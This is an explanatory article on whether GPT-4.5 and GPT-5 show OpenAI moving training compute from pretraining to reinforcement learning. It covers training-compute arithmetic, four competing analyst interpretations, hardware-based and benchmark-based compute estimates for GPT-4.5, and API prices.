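# GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as evidence that AI training budgets moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning

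## What GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are, and how such models are trained

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are large language models, programs that respond to requests by generating text piece by piece. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-4.5 was the largest model OpenAI had released, and its gains came mainly from more pretraining, the text prediction used to train every earlier GPT. GPT-5 did better at many tasks, including coding. Yet outside estimates suggest that GPT-5 took less computation to train, and that a much larger share of it went to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and each attempt is scored. Some analysts took this as evidence that AI developers had moved their budgets from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The strength of that evidence depends on how a few technical terms are defined and how much OpenAI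 has disclosed about the two models.

### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and code, split into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

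The usual measure of a base model is its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that word after "I really like". A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so lower is better. Log-perplexity is the average over all the tokens of a text, and developers compute it on text held out of the training data. It measures how well a model predicts text rather than how well it performs tasks, but Raschka finds that it still tracks perceived real-world performance remarkably well.

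Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. A developer may also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

Reinforcement learning (RL) gained a second use with OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024. The main aim of this training is to solve problems whose answers a program can check, rather than to please a human judge. *DARTS* (2026), a paper on speeding up such training, describes a cycle with two phases. First, the current model writes attempts at a batch of problems, for instance in mathematics, and a verifier scores each one. Then an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters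 so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely, and the cycle repeats with the adjusted model. Models that go through enough of this training learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and are called reasoning models.

This kind of RL depends on pretraining. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, so the base model must already be good enough to succeed some of the time. Raschka says pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training helps it access that knowledge. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining even more weight. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the other methods as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Not everyone would rank the stages that way, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are among the better test cases because GPT-4.5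 relies so heavily on pretraining and GPT-5 on RL.

### Why reinforcement learning spends so long generating attempts

Pretraining uses a fixed body of existing text, whereas RL has to generate its own training data. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) points out that the trainer must keep generating new attempts because the model changes with every update.

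Generating answers takes up most of the time in RL training. *SRT* (2026) reports that generation took 65 per cent of training time, averaged over four RL algorithms, in experiments with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it can take up to 70 per cent of a run's computational resources when answers can be as long as 16,000 tokens, and predicts that the share will rise as models take on longer tasks. Both figures come from research on models much smaller than OpenAI's, so they are better evidence of how RL training works in general than of how GPT-5 was trained.

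During pretraining, a chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once because the whole passage already exists. When a model writes, it must finish each token before it begins the next, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again at every step. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the model writes, and much of the chip's capacity for arithmetic goes unused. The model's attempts during reinforcement learning also vary in length. Most end quickly but a few run very long, and many chips sit idle until the last one finishes.

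### Counting the computation

The unit for training computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining there is a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out the reasoning behind this rule, and the appendix to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), repeats it. To make a forecast, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. To learn from the error, it then works backwards to calculate how the loss depends on the parameters and how it depends on the network's intermediate values. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as the forecast, which adds 4 FLOP for a total of 6. The rule counts only active parameters because many recent models use only part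 of their parameters for any one token. It leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model takes in at once, but this is small as long as the network is wide compared with that length.

Pretraining a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose the developer then trains the same model with RL, and it generates 100 billion tokens of attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts three computations for each token: a forward pass to generate it (2 FLOP per parameter), a forward pass through a reference model for comparison (2), and a normal training step to learn from it (6). That adds up to 10 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the RL stage uses 10 × 10^11 × 10^11 = 10^23 FLOP, less than 2 per cent of the pretraining compute.

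Generation accounts for only a fifth of that sum. The common claim that RL spends most of its computation on generating attempts is therefore true only if computation is measured in chip time rather than FLOP. If generation took 65 per cent of the time but only 20 per cent of the arithmetic, the chips would do about a seventh as much arithmetic per hour while generating as during the rest of the cycle. For this reason some analysts measure training runs in H100-hours. One H100-hour is an hour's use of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An RL run looks bigger relative to a pretraining run in H100-hours than in FLOP, so an estimate of how far budgets moved can depend on the unit used.

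The research organisation Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean the computation in the final run that produced the released model, including both pretraining and post-training. R&D compute is all the computation the developer uses for research and training, including experiments and runs that failed or never led to a product. A company can reduce its training compute while increasing its R&D compute, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably did so with GPT-5.

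### The hundredfold steps between generations

GPT-5 would have attracted less notice under another name, because its number implied a large increase in training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had historically raised training compute around a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such increase would have meant about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, a million times all the compute used to train GPT-2. GPT-5 is three generations after GPT-2, and 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. On the same scale, a half-number such as 4.5 suggests half a step, or about a tenfold increase, since 10 × 10 is 100.

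The pattern rests on only three steps, and the figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate because OpenAI did not publish that model's compute either. The pattern still led people to expect that GPT-5 would be far larger than any earlier model, but Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### GPT-4.5, February 2025

OpenAI's internal name for GPT-4.5 was Orion. In late 2024, several news reports described OpenAI's next big model as behind schedule and over budget, setting off a debate about whether larger training runs were still worthwhile. On 12 February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a roadmap on X. *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said Orion would be released as GPT-4.5 and would be the company's last model without a chain of thought. He said GPT-5 would follow within "weeks/months"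 and merge the GPT line with the reasoning models.

GPT-4.5 was the last flagship model OpenAI released without RL for reasoning. Some coverage took Altman's statement to mean the end of pretraining as a method, but his claim was narrower, since reasoning models also start from a pretrained model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview", at first only to developers and to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. In the launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI called the model its "largest and best model for chat yet". It described two ways to improve models. One was unsupervised learning, its term for the text prediction done in pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the newest example. The other was reasoning, with o1 and the smaller o3-mini as examples. OpenAI expected the two to complement each other, with models like GPT-4.5 serving as a stronger foundation for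 later reasoning models.

In the original system card, the technical and safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", although it was the company's largest language model. The company removed the line hours later, for reasons Kahn (2025) called unclear in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*. Interconnects' newsletter article *GPT-4.5* also found the line missing from the updated card. In context, the sentence was more about the model's abilities than its size. The same passage said that GPT-4.5 brought no new frontier capabilities compared with the earlier reasoning models and performed below o1 and o3-mini on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities.

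Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI originally meant Orion to be GPT-5, but named it GPT-4.5 when the model did not show a large enough improvement across the board. Epoch AI also thinks it likely that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5. Neither is confirmation from OpenAI, but the account fits reports from late 2024. If the account is right, OpenAI tried the usual approach to building GPT-5 before it switched to another.

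GPT-4.5 was available to developers only briefly. OpenAI warned in its launch post that the model was so large and expensive to run that it might not stay in the API, the interface through which outside developers build a model into their own software. On 14 April 2025, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July and suggested the newer GPT-4.1 as a replacement. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), reproduces the notice. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the news site VentureBeat that individual users could still select GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT (*OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API*, 2025).

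### GPT-5, August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a name that covers several models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. Smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. GPT-5 became the default in ChatGPT for all signed-in users, replacing GPT-4o (the company's standard chat model), GPT-4.5, the reasoning model o3 and other models.

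OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists a predecessor for each of GPT-5's component models. The fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeds GPT-4o, a smaller chat model than GPT-4.5, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, succeeds o3. GPT-4.5 is not on the list. By OpenAI's account, then, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 belong to two lines of development more than they are older and newer versions of one model. At launch OpenAI did not say whether the fast model and the reasoning model were built from the same base model, so an estimate of GPT-5's training compute has to specify which part it covers.

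OpenAI also retired the original versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced that January (OpenAI, 2026). It lists 11 December 2026 as their last day in the API.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI said that for GPT-4.5 it had scaled up compute and data and improved the architecture and optimisation. It trained the model on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, using public data, data from partners and datasets made in-house. Post-training combined supervised fine-tuning and RLHF with new techniques that used data from smaller models, whereas distillation usually trains smaller models on data from larger ones. In a later discussion of the project, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the run needed more compute than any one cluster could supply, so the company had to spread it over several.

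OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's parameter count, training tokens or training FLOP. The closest it came to a figure was a remark in the launch post that each new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* inferred from this that the company had possibly used ten times more computation. OpenAI also wrote in the original system card that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", but efficiency refers to what a developer gets from a given amount of computation, not to the size of the training run.

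OpenAI disclosed even less about GPT-5. It again named Azure, and it listed broad kinds of data: public internet text, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. It said that the thinking models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but not how much of it they received. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the model and router architectures, the training methods and the data as undisclosed. When Pachocki published pretraining losses for a series of OpenAI's base models in November 2026, Raschka welcomed the rare openness and said he would still love to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

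## Four readings of the contrast between the two models

OpenAI disclosed so little about either budget that analysts had to explain the contrast using prices, test scores, press reports and their own estimates of compute. Most accept that the contrast exists, but they disagree about why the company changed its approach, and so about what it and its competitors would do next.

### A temporary reallocation

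Epoch AI published the fullest version of this view on 26 September 2025. It argued that RL improved models more per dollar than pretraining did at the time, and that OpenAI focused on RL until that advantage ended.

Developers could improve their models with little extra compute because they had been using so little on post-training. Epoch AI says that until recently most language models took about a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made extra post-training far more productive, so that tripling it became at least as useful as tripling pretraining. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1, tripling pretraining adds 200 units and tripling post-training adds 2, so a developer short of chips would triple post-training first.

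Epoch AI thinks time was the main reason OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the new training. Scaling up RL takes many experiments, and each one is slower and more expensive on a large model. Good post-training data also takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

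The same arithmetic suggests why the change should be temporary. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1, a tenfold increase in post-training raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9 per cent. The next two tenfold increases raise it to 200 and then 1,100. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would grow from a hundredth of pretraining to equal size in eight months, and scaling RL further would then add heavily to the total. Epoch AI concluded that the growth could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that a shortage of good pretraining data or of RL tasks might prove it wrong.

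Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made much the same prediction in a post that Transformer quotes. McGrew wrote that pretraining is "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Returns are log-linear when each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Pretraining had long had log-linear returns, and McGrew expected RL to have them too once developers had used up the easy gains.

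This reading also assumes that GPT-4.5 performed decently for its size, since otherwise OpenAI would have had no reason to go back to large pretraining runs. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tried to check this using Meta's Llama 3 models. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training methods had little time to improve between releases, so differences between the models should mostly reflect pretraining compute. tmychow fitted a trend of benchmark scores against compute for these models and extended it to GPT-4.5, assuming that GPT-4.5 took ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. On this view, people were disappointed because they compared GPT-4.5 with the many improved models that OpenAI had released since GPT-4, rather than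 with GPT-4 itself.

tmychow also gives a reason for pretraining to return that does not depend on RL running out. Customers want help with many different things, and a developer who relies on RL has to train for each of them, sometimes making the model worse at something else. Reasoning models also write long chains of thought, and somebody has to pay for every token. At some point it becomes cheaper to run a bigger model that needs fewer tokens to reach the answer.

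### Falling returns to pretraining

A more pessimistic explanation is that OpenAI turned to RL because a much larger pretraining run had bought too little.

This claim can be true even if the scaling laws still hold. A scaling law relates training compute to pretraining loss, and the loss can keep falling as predicted while each further drop helps users less. That could happen, for example, if a model has already learned from most of the informative text and the remaining text adds little. In a discussion excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, a member of OpenAI's team said that the loss scales predictably and that a lower loss means greater intelligence in "intangible" ways. Someone who believes in falling returns can accept the first point and dispute the second.

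The argument began before GPT-4.5 came out. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* pointed out that for about a year the leading developers had released surprisingly good small models but no dramatically better large ones. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs. According to The Information, Orion improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

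*Scaling Laws*, by Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches AI chips and data centres, gave a very different account. It dismissed the talk of an end to scaling as "fear, uncertainty and doubt". It reported that Anthropic had finished training its large Claude 3.5 Opus, which had performed well, but had used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. It hinted that OpenAI was doing something similar with Orion. Understanding AI said both accounts could be true. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for its best reasoning model, so it knew that some customers would pay a lot for a sufficiently powerful system. If Orion had been dramatically better than the smaller models, OpenAI could have sold it at a high price too.

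Two months later OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, reviewed it in *GPT 4.5*, an Interconnects article. He found no clear jump in measured capabilities from the increase in size, and the model ranked in the middle on most coding and technical tests. In his view, the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had taken the experience of using a model from okay to good, whereas GPT-4.5 took it from great to really great. He admitted that he had expected this round of scaling to still have obvious effects, and concluded that scaling up pretraining alone would not bring breakthroughs like the earlier ones.

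Lambert wrote that scaling language models "is not dead" and called GPT-4.5 "ahead of its time", although people sometimes cite the review as a verdict against scaling. RL seemed to work better on bigger models, so the real value of a model like GPT-4.5 would appear once developers combined it with reasoning. Lambert expected that within as little as a year most models in use would be as large as GPT-4.5 and also fast. Of the four readings, this forecast best fits a temporary reallocation.

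Ilya Sutskever's most quoted remark concerns a different issue, the limited supply of training data. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. In December 2024, at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, he said "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He reasoned that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet, and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. He gave the talk more than two months before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, and his argument does not concern how that model turned out. He had changed his mind since his time at OpenAI, when he called the data situation "still quite good", according to Understanding AI.

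Sutskever went further in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that making everything a hundred times bigger would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. He thought that the field was leaving an age of scaling, in which a company could count on some return on its investment, and going back to an age of research. He also said that developers now used more compute for RL than for pretraining, but he attributed this to "what people say on Twitter", which makes it weaker evidence than a claim based on inside knowledge.

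*How Well Does RL Scale?*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord on 20 October 2025, gives the bleakest reading. The essay assumes that pretraining had stalled and argues that RL cannot take its place. Ord estimates that developers must increase RL compute 10,000-fold to match the improvement from letting a model use 100 times as much compute while answering. A gain as large as a full GPT generation would take roughly a millionfold increase in RL compute. He argues that the early gains required little extra compute only because RL started from such a small base.

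Ord and Epoch AI therefore agree about why RL improved models so much for its cost, and both expected this to end soon. Epoch AI expected developers to go back to larger training runs. Ord thought they would have to rely on models that think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses the model. He suggested that the industry may no longer have a way to use more compute to make models more intelligent, as opposed to having them spend more time on each problem.

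### Failed runs and missing hardware

Others put the trouble with OpenAI or its equipment, and draw no conclusion about pretraining itself.

*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball 2025), published by SemiAnalysis in late November 2025, makes the bluntest claim. It says that since releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI's leading researchers had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run that led to a widely deployed frontier model. The deployment condition matters because OpenAI had finished GPT-4.5 and sold it for a while. The article contrasts this record with that of Google, which had just released Gemini 3 after training it entirely on its own TPU chips. It ranks Gemini 3 among the two best models in the world and describes pretraining as still the hardest and most resource-intensive task for AI hardware. If Google's large runs were succeeding while OpenAI's were not, the problem was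 more likely to be with OpenAI than with pretraining itself. Sutskever, again citing Twitter, also told Dwarkesh Patel that month that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

A second version of the argument, common among commentators on AI forums, does not assume that any training run failed. While a model generates text, the chips serving it must keep its parameters in fast memory. Servers in early 2025 typically joined eight Nvidia chips, and the commentators guess that GPT-4.5 was so big that it was slow and expensive to run on them. On this view, the model was better suited to Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 system, which joins 72 chips in one rack and has far more memory for a single model, but these racks became available in quantity too late for GPT-4.5's release.

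The same shortage would have kept OpenAI from giving GPT-4.5 much RL. RL requires the model to write an enormous number of attempts, so a model that is slow and expensive to serve is also slow and expensive to train this way. OpenAI would then have started with smaller models because it could run them. On this reading, the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models was not a fair test of pretraining, because nobody outside OpenAI had seen what a model of GPT-4.5's size could do after the same RL.

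OpenAI's limited supply of chips may also explain the contrast. According to Transformer, You estimated that the hundredfold increase expected of GPT-5 would have used around half of the company's chips for three months, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible". Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that people were declaring pretraining over before the new data centres had opened, and asked them to "let the labs cook".

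This explanation overlaps with the temporary reallocation, and Transformer combines the two. They differ over what OpenAI would have done with better hardware. It would still have chosen RL first if RL was simply the better buy, but it would have scaled pretraining and RL at the same time if hardware was the obstacle. Those who believe in falling returns can also reply to the hardware argument that a model too expensive to serve is a poor return on its training cost, however low its loss. The faster newer chips bring down the cost of serving, the weaker that reply becomes.

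### Too little evidence

The first three readings assume that the contrast between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is evidence about training budgets in general. The fourth is that it may not be. No prominent figure advocates this view, and its best points come from caveats by people who hold one of the other three.

Both budgets are outside estimates. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than GPT-5 but calls the exact numbers uncertain. Such estimates can be wrong without anyone outside the company knowing. Shortly after Lambert published the GPT-4.5 review, Anthropic got in touch to say that another recent model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. OpenAI sent no comparable correction about GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Ord notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes when it published its charts of o1's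 performance.

It is also unclear what belongs in the budget. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI combined training compute and research compute into one figure because it could not tell how the company distinguishes them. If OpenAI used a large teacher model to write training data for a smaller model, some of the teacher's cost arguably belongs to the smaller model. Epoch AI raises this problem but does not settle it. Lambert thought that OpenAI's other models would probably not have been so good without GPT-4.5. If that also holds for GPT-5, part of the cost of pretraining GPT-4.5 belongs in GPT-5's budget.

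The two products also had different purposes. GPT-4.5 was a research preview, whereas GPT-5 had to serve everyone who signed in to ChatGPT. A company might well choose a smaller model for that job, whatever it believed about the best way to train models. Epoch AI accepts that the cost of serving users may have influenced the choice but is unsure how much, since OpenAI could also have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

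Finally, both models come from one company, OpenAI. Epoch AI offers wider evidence, reporting that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, and Ord reads a chart from the Grok 4 launch as suggesting that xAI used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. RL's share can evidently grow without a cut in pretraining. A sceptic would want to see pretraining budgets fall at several companies before agreeing that money had moved from pretraining to RL.

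### Where the readings part

The disagreement comes down to six questions.

- How much compute did each model take? The idea of a reallocation rests on GPT-5 having used less in total, with RL making up a larger share. If its RL was big enough to close the gap, OpenAI spent a similar amount in a different way.

- How good was the pretraining? A GPT-4.5 base model that was on trend would count against a failed run, though it would still leave room to argue that the trend had stopped being worth the money. OpenAI's own figures have not ended this argument. Raschka takes the losses published in November 2026 as support for the view that pretraining never plateaued and only drew less attention than RL, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with GPT-4.5 as an exception.

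- What did extra RL buy? Epoch AI and Ord both say it was cheap at first. They differ over how fast the gains shrink as the spending grows, and over whether larger pretraining runs would then be the better investment.

- Which practical limits mattered? Chips, memory, data, the cost of serving users and the pressure to release something could each have kept OpenAI from building a larger GPT-5. Some of these limits go away when new data centres open. A shortage of text does not.

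- What counts as the budget? The final training run may have shrunk while spending on experiments grew, and the cost of a teacher model can go in either column.

- Did the change last? Epoch AI expected a return to larger training runs, and Ord expected developers to depend on longer thinking. By late 2026 there was something to check these forecasts against. OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years from 2022 to 2025, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, but a falling loss can come from better methods and data as well as from more compute.

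## How much computation each model took to train

GPT-5 may well have taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI has never published either figure. Outside estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of almost nine, and Epoch AI, which made the fullest case that GPT-5 took less, gave no FLOP figure for GPT-5. The strength of the evidence depends on where the estimates come from and how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

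### Estimating an undisclosed run

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, describes three methods for estimating training compute when the developer has not disclosed it. Epoch prefers to count the operations directly, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. This method cannot be used for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 because OpenAI has not published their parameter or token counts.

The next best method starts from the hardware:

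training FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for one another, so a large run typically reaches 30 to 50 per cent.

Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer. An A100 can do roughly 3 × 10^14 operations per second. If the chips ran for 95 days at about a third of that speed, the total comes to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

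When Epoch doesn't even know what hardware a model was trained on, it makes a rough estimate of the training compute from the model's benchmark scores, since more compute usually means better scores. Epoch has used both the hardware method and the benchmark method on GPT-4.5, and the two estimates are very different.

### GPT-4.5 from its chips and training time

The hardware estimate comes from Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch chose this method because it had better evidence about the chips and the duration than about the number of FLOP. For each input, it gave a low and a high value, the 10th and 90th percentiles of what it considered plausible. The last three rows of this table show the product of the low values and the product of the high values.

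| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3 |
| H100-hours | 86 million | 396 million |
| Cost | $130 million | $1.2 billion |
| Training FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 |

The FLOP row assumes that an H100 can do 10^15 operations per second and that the run achieved 40 per cent of that. Neither assumption is Epoch's. At the low end, 40,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours is 86 million H100-hours. Multiplying that by 3,600 seconds per hour and by 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

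Epoch based the number of chips on a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, using satellite images and a third party's estimate. It thought the run probably lasted from May to September 2024. The price is based on an industry norm of about $2 per H100-hour.

Combining the extreme values of both inputs overstates the range. If there is a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI used 40,000 chips or fewer, and an independent one-in-ten chance that the run lasted 90 days or less, the chance of both is one in a hundred. If the two inputs are independent and follow log-normal distributions, so that each is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor, the middle 80 per cent of outcomes runs from about 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with a midpoint near 2.7 × 10^26. The same method gives a cost between about $205 million and $750 million, with a midpoint near $390 million.

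Assuming utilisation of 30 per cent at the low end and 50 per cent at the high end would widen the full range further, to between 0.9 × 10^26 and 7.1 × 10^26. The estimate also depends on the number format, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. OpenAI's staff have mentioned work on low-precision training for GPT-4.5, but not how much of the run used it. OpenAI's chief system architect said the run was spread over several clusters, so some of the chips may not have been in Goodyear.

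The hardware range is consistent with a cruder estimate based on the name GPT-4.5, which suggested a tenfold increase over GPT-4. Ten times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

### GPT-4.5 from its benchmark scores

In a separate list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about half the low end of the hardware range and a quarter of its midpoint. Epoch marks the entry "low-precision".

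To estimate GPT-4.5's training compute, Epoch collected the benchmark scores of models whose training compute is known. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute and found the compute at which the curve reached GPT-4.5's score. The estimate is the median across all available benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute. These estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-v2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24.

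An error of a factor of five would put GPT-4.5 as high as 3.2 × 10^26, well inside the hardware range, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. They also measure slightly different things. The benchmark method gives the compute that a typical efficient model of the time would have needed to match GPT-4.5's scores. This estimate will be too low if OpenAI used its compute less efficiently than that, or if the extra compute improved abilities that these benchmarks hardly measure. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an attempt to reconstruct which OpenAI model came from which, says GPT-4.5 has deep world knowledge and a low rate of made-up facts, but that the much cheaper GPT-4.1 beat it on most benchmarks.

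The curve can also overestimate compute, because training methods improve and a newer model can match an older one's scores with less. Epoch declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way for that reason. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so the same bias should make the estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 too high.

A total of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP seems low for the hardware. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would take about 44 million H100-hours, or 46 days on 40,000 chips. That is about half the shortest duration Epoch considered plausible, even on the smallest cluster. Over 90 days, the same chips would have run at about 21 per cent utilisation, well below the usual range.

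Prices also suggest that GPT-4.5 took more than 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. AI Futures Project guesses from the gap between the prices of GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o that GPT-4.5 is about five times as large. Epoch's list puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, also from benchmark scores. If OpenAI had trained both models on the same number of tokens, GPT-4.5 would have taken about 1.9 × 10^26. It would have taken 6.4 × 10^25 only if OpenAI had trained it on a third as many tokens as GPT-4o. That is possible, because developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient to make them cheap to run. But it would be a surprising choice for a model that was probably meant to be GPT-5.

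The hardware range therefore deserves more weight. Epoch does not seem to take its lower entry for GPT-4.5 very literally either. In the same list, its comment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 describes GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 as "next-generation" models of comparable scale, and it lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26.

The lower entry also can't show whether GPT-4.5 performed well for its pretraining compute. Epoch AI inferred the compute from the model's benchmark scores, so the scores will roughly match the estimate however much compute was actually used. Epoch AI's guide warns against using such estimates to study how benchmark scores relate to compute.

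To show how cheap post-training was, Epoch AI's essay on GPT-5 uses illustrative figures of around $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it. In a footnote, Epoch AI puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less. At $2 per H100-hour and the same assumptions as before, $200 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and $500 million about 3.6 × 10^26, both within the hardware range.

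### Which base model GPT-5 used

OpenAI has not said what GPT-5's base model was. The only direct evidence is the pretraining losses that Pachocki published in November 2026. The rest is indirect and comes mostly from the product.

The most obvious clue is the price. These are API prices in dollars per million tokens from around the time of GPT-5's release, except for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already withdrawn from the API.

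| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 75.00 | 150.00 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.25 | 10.00 |

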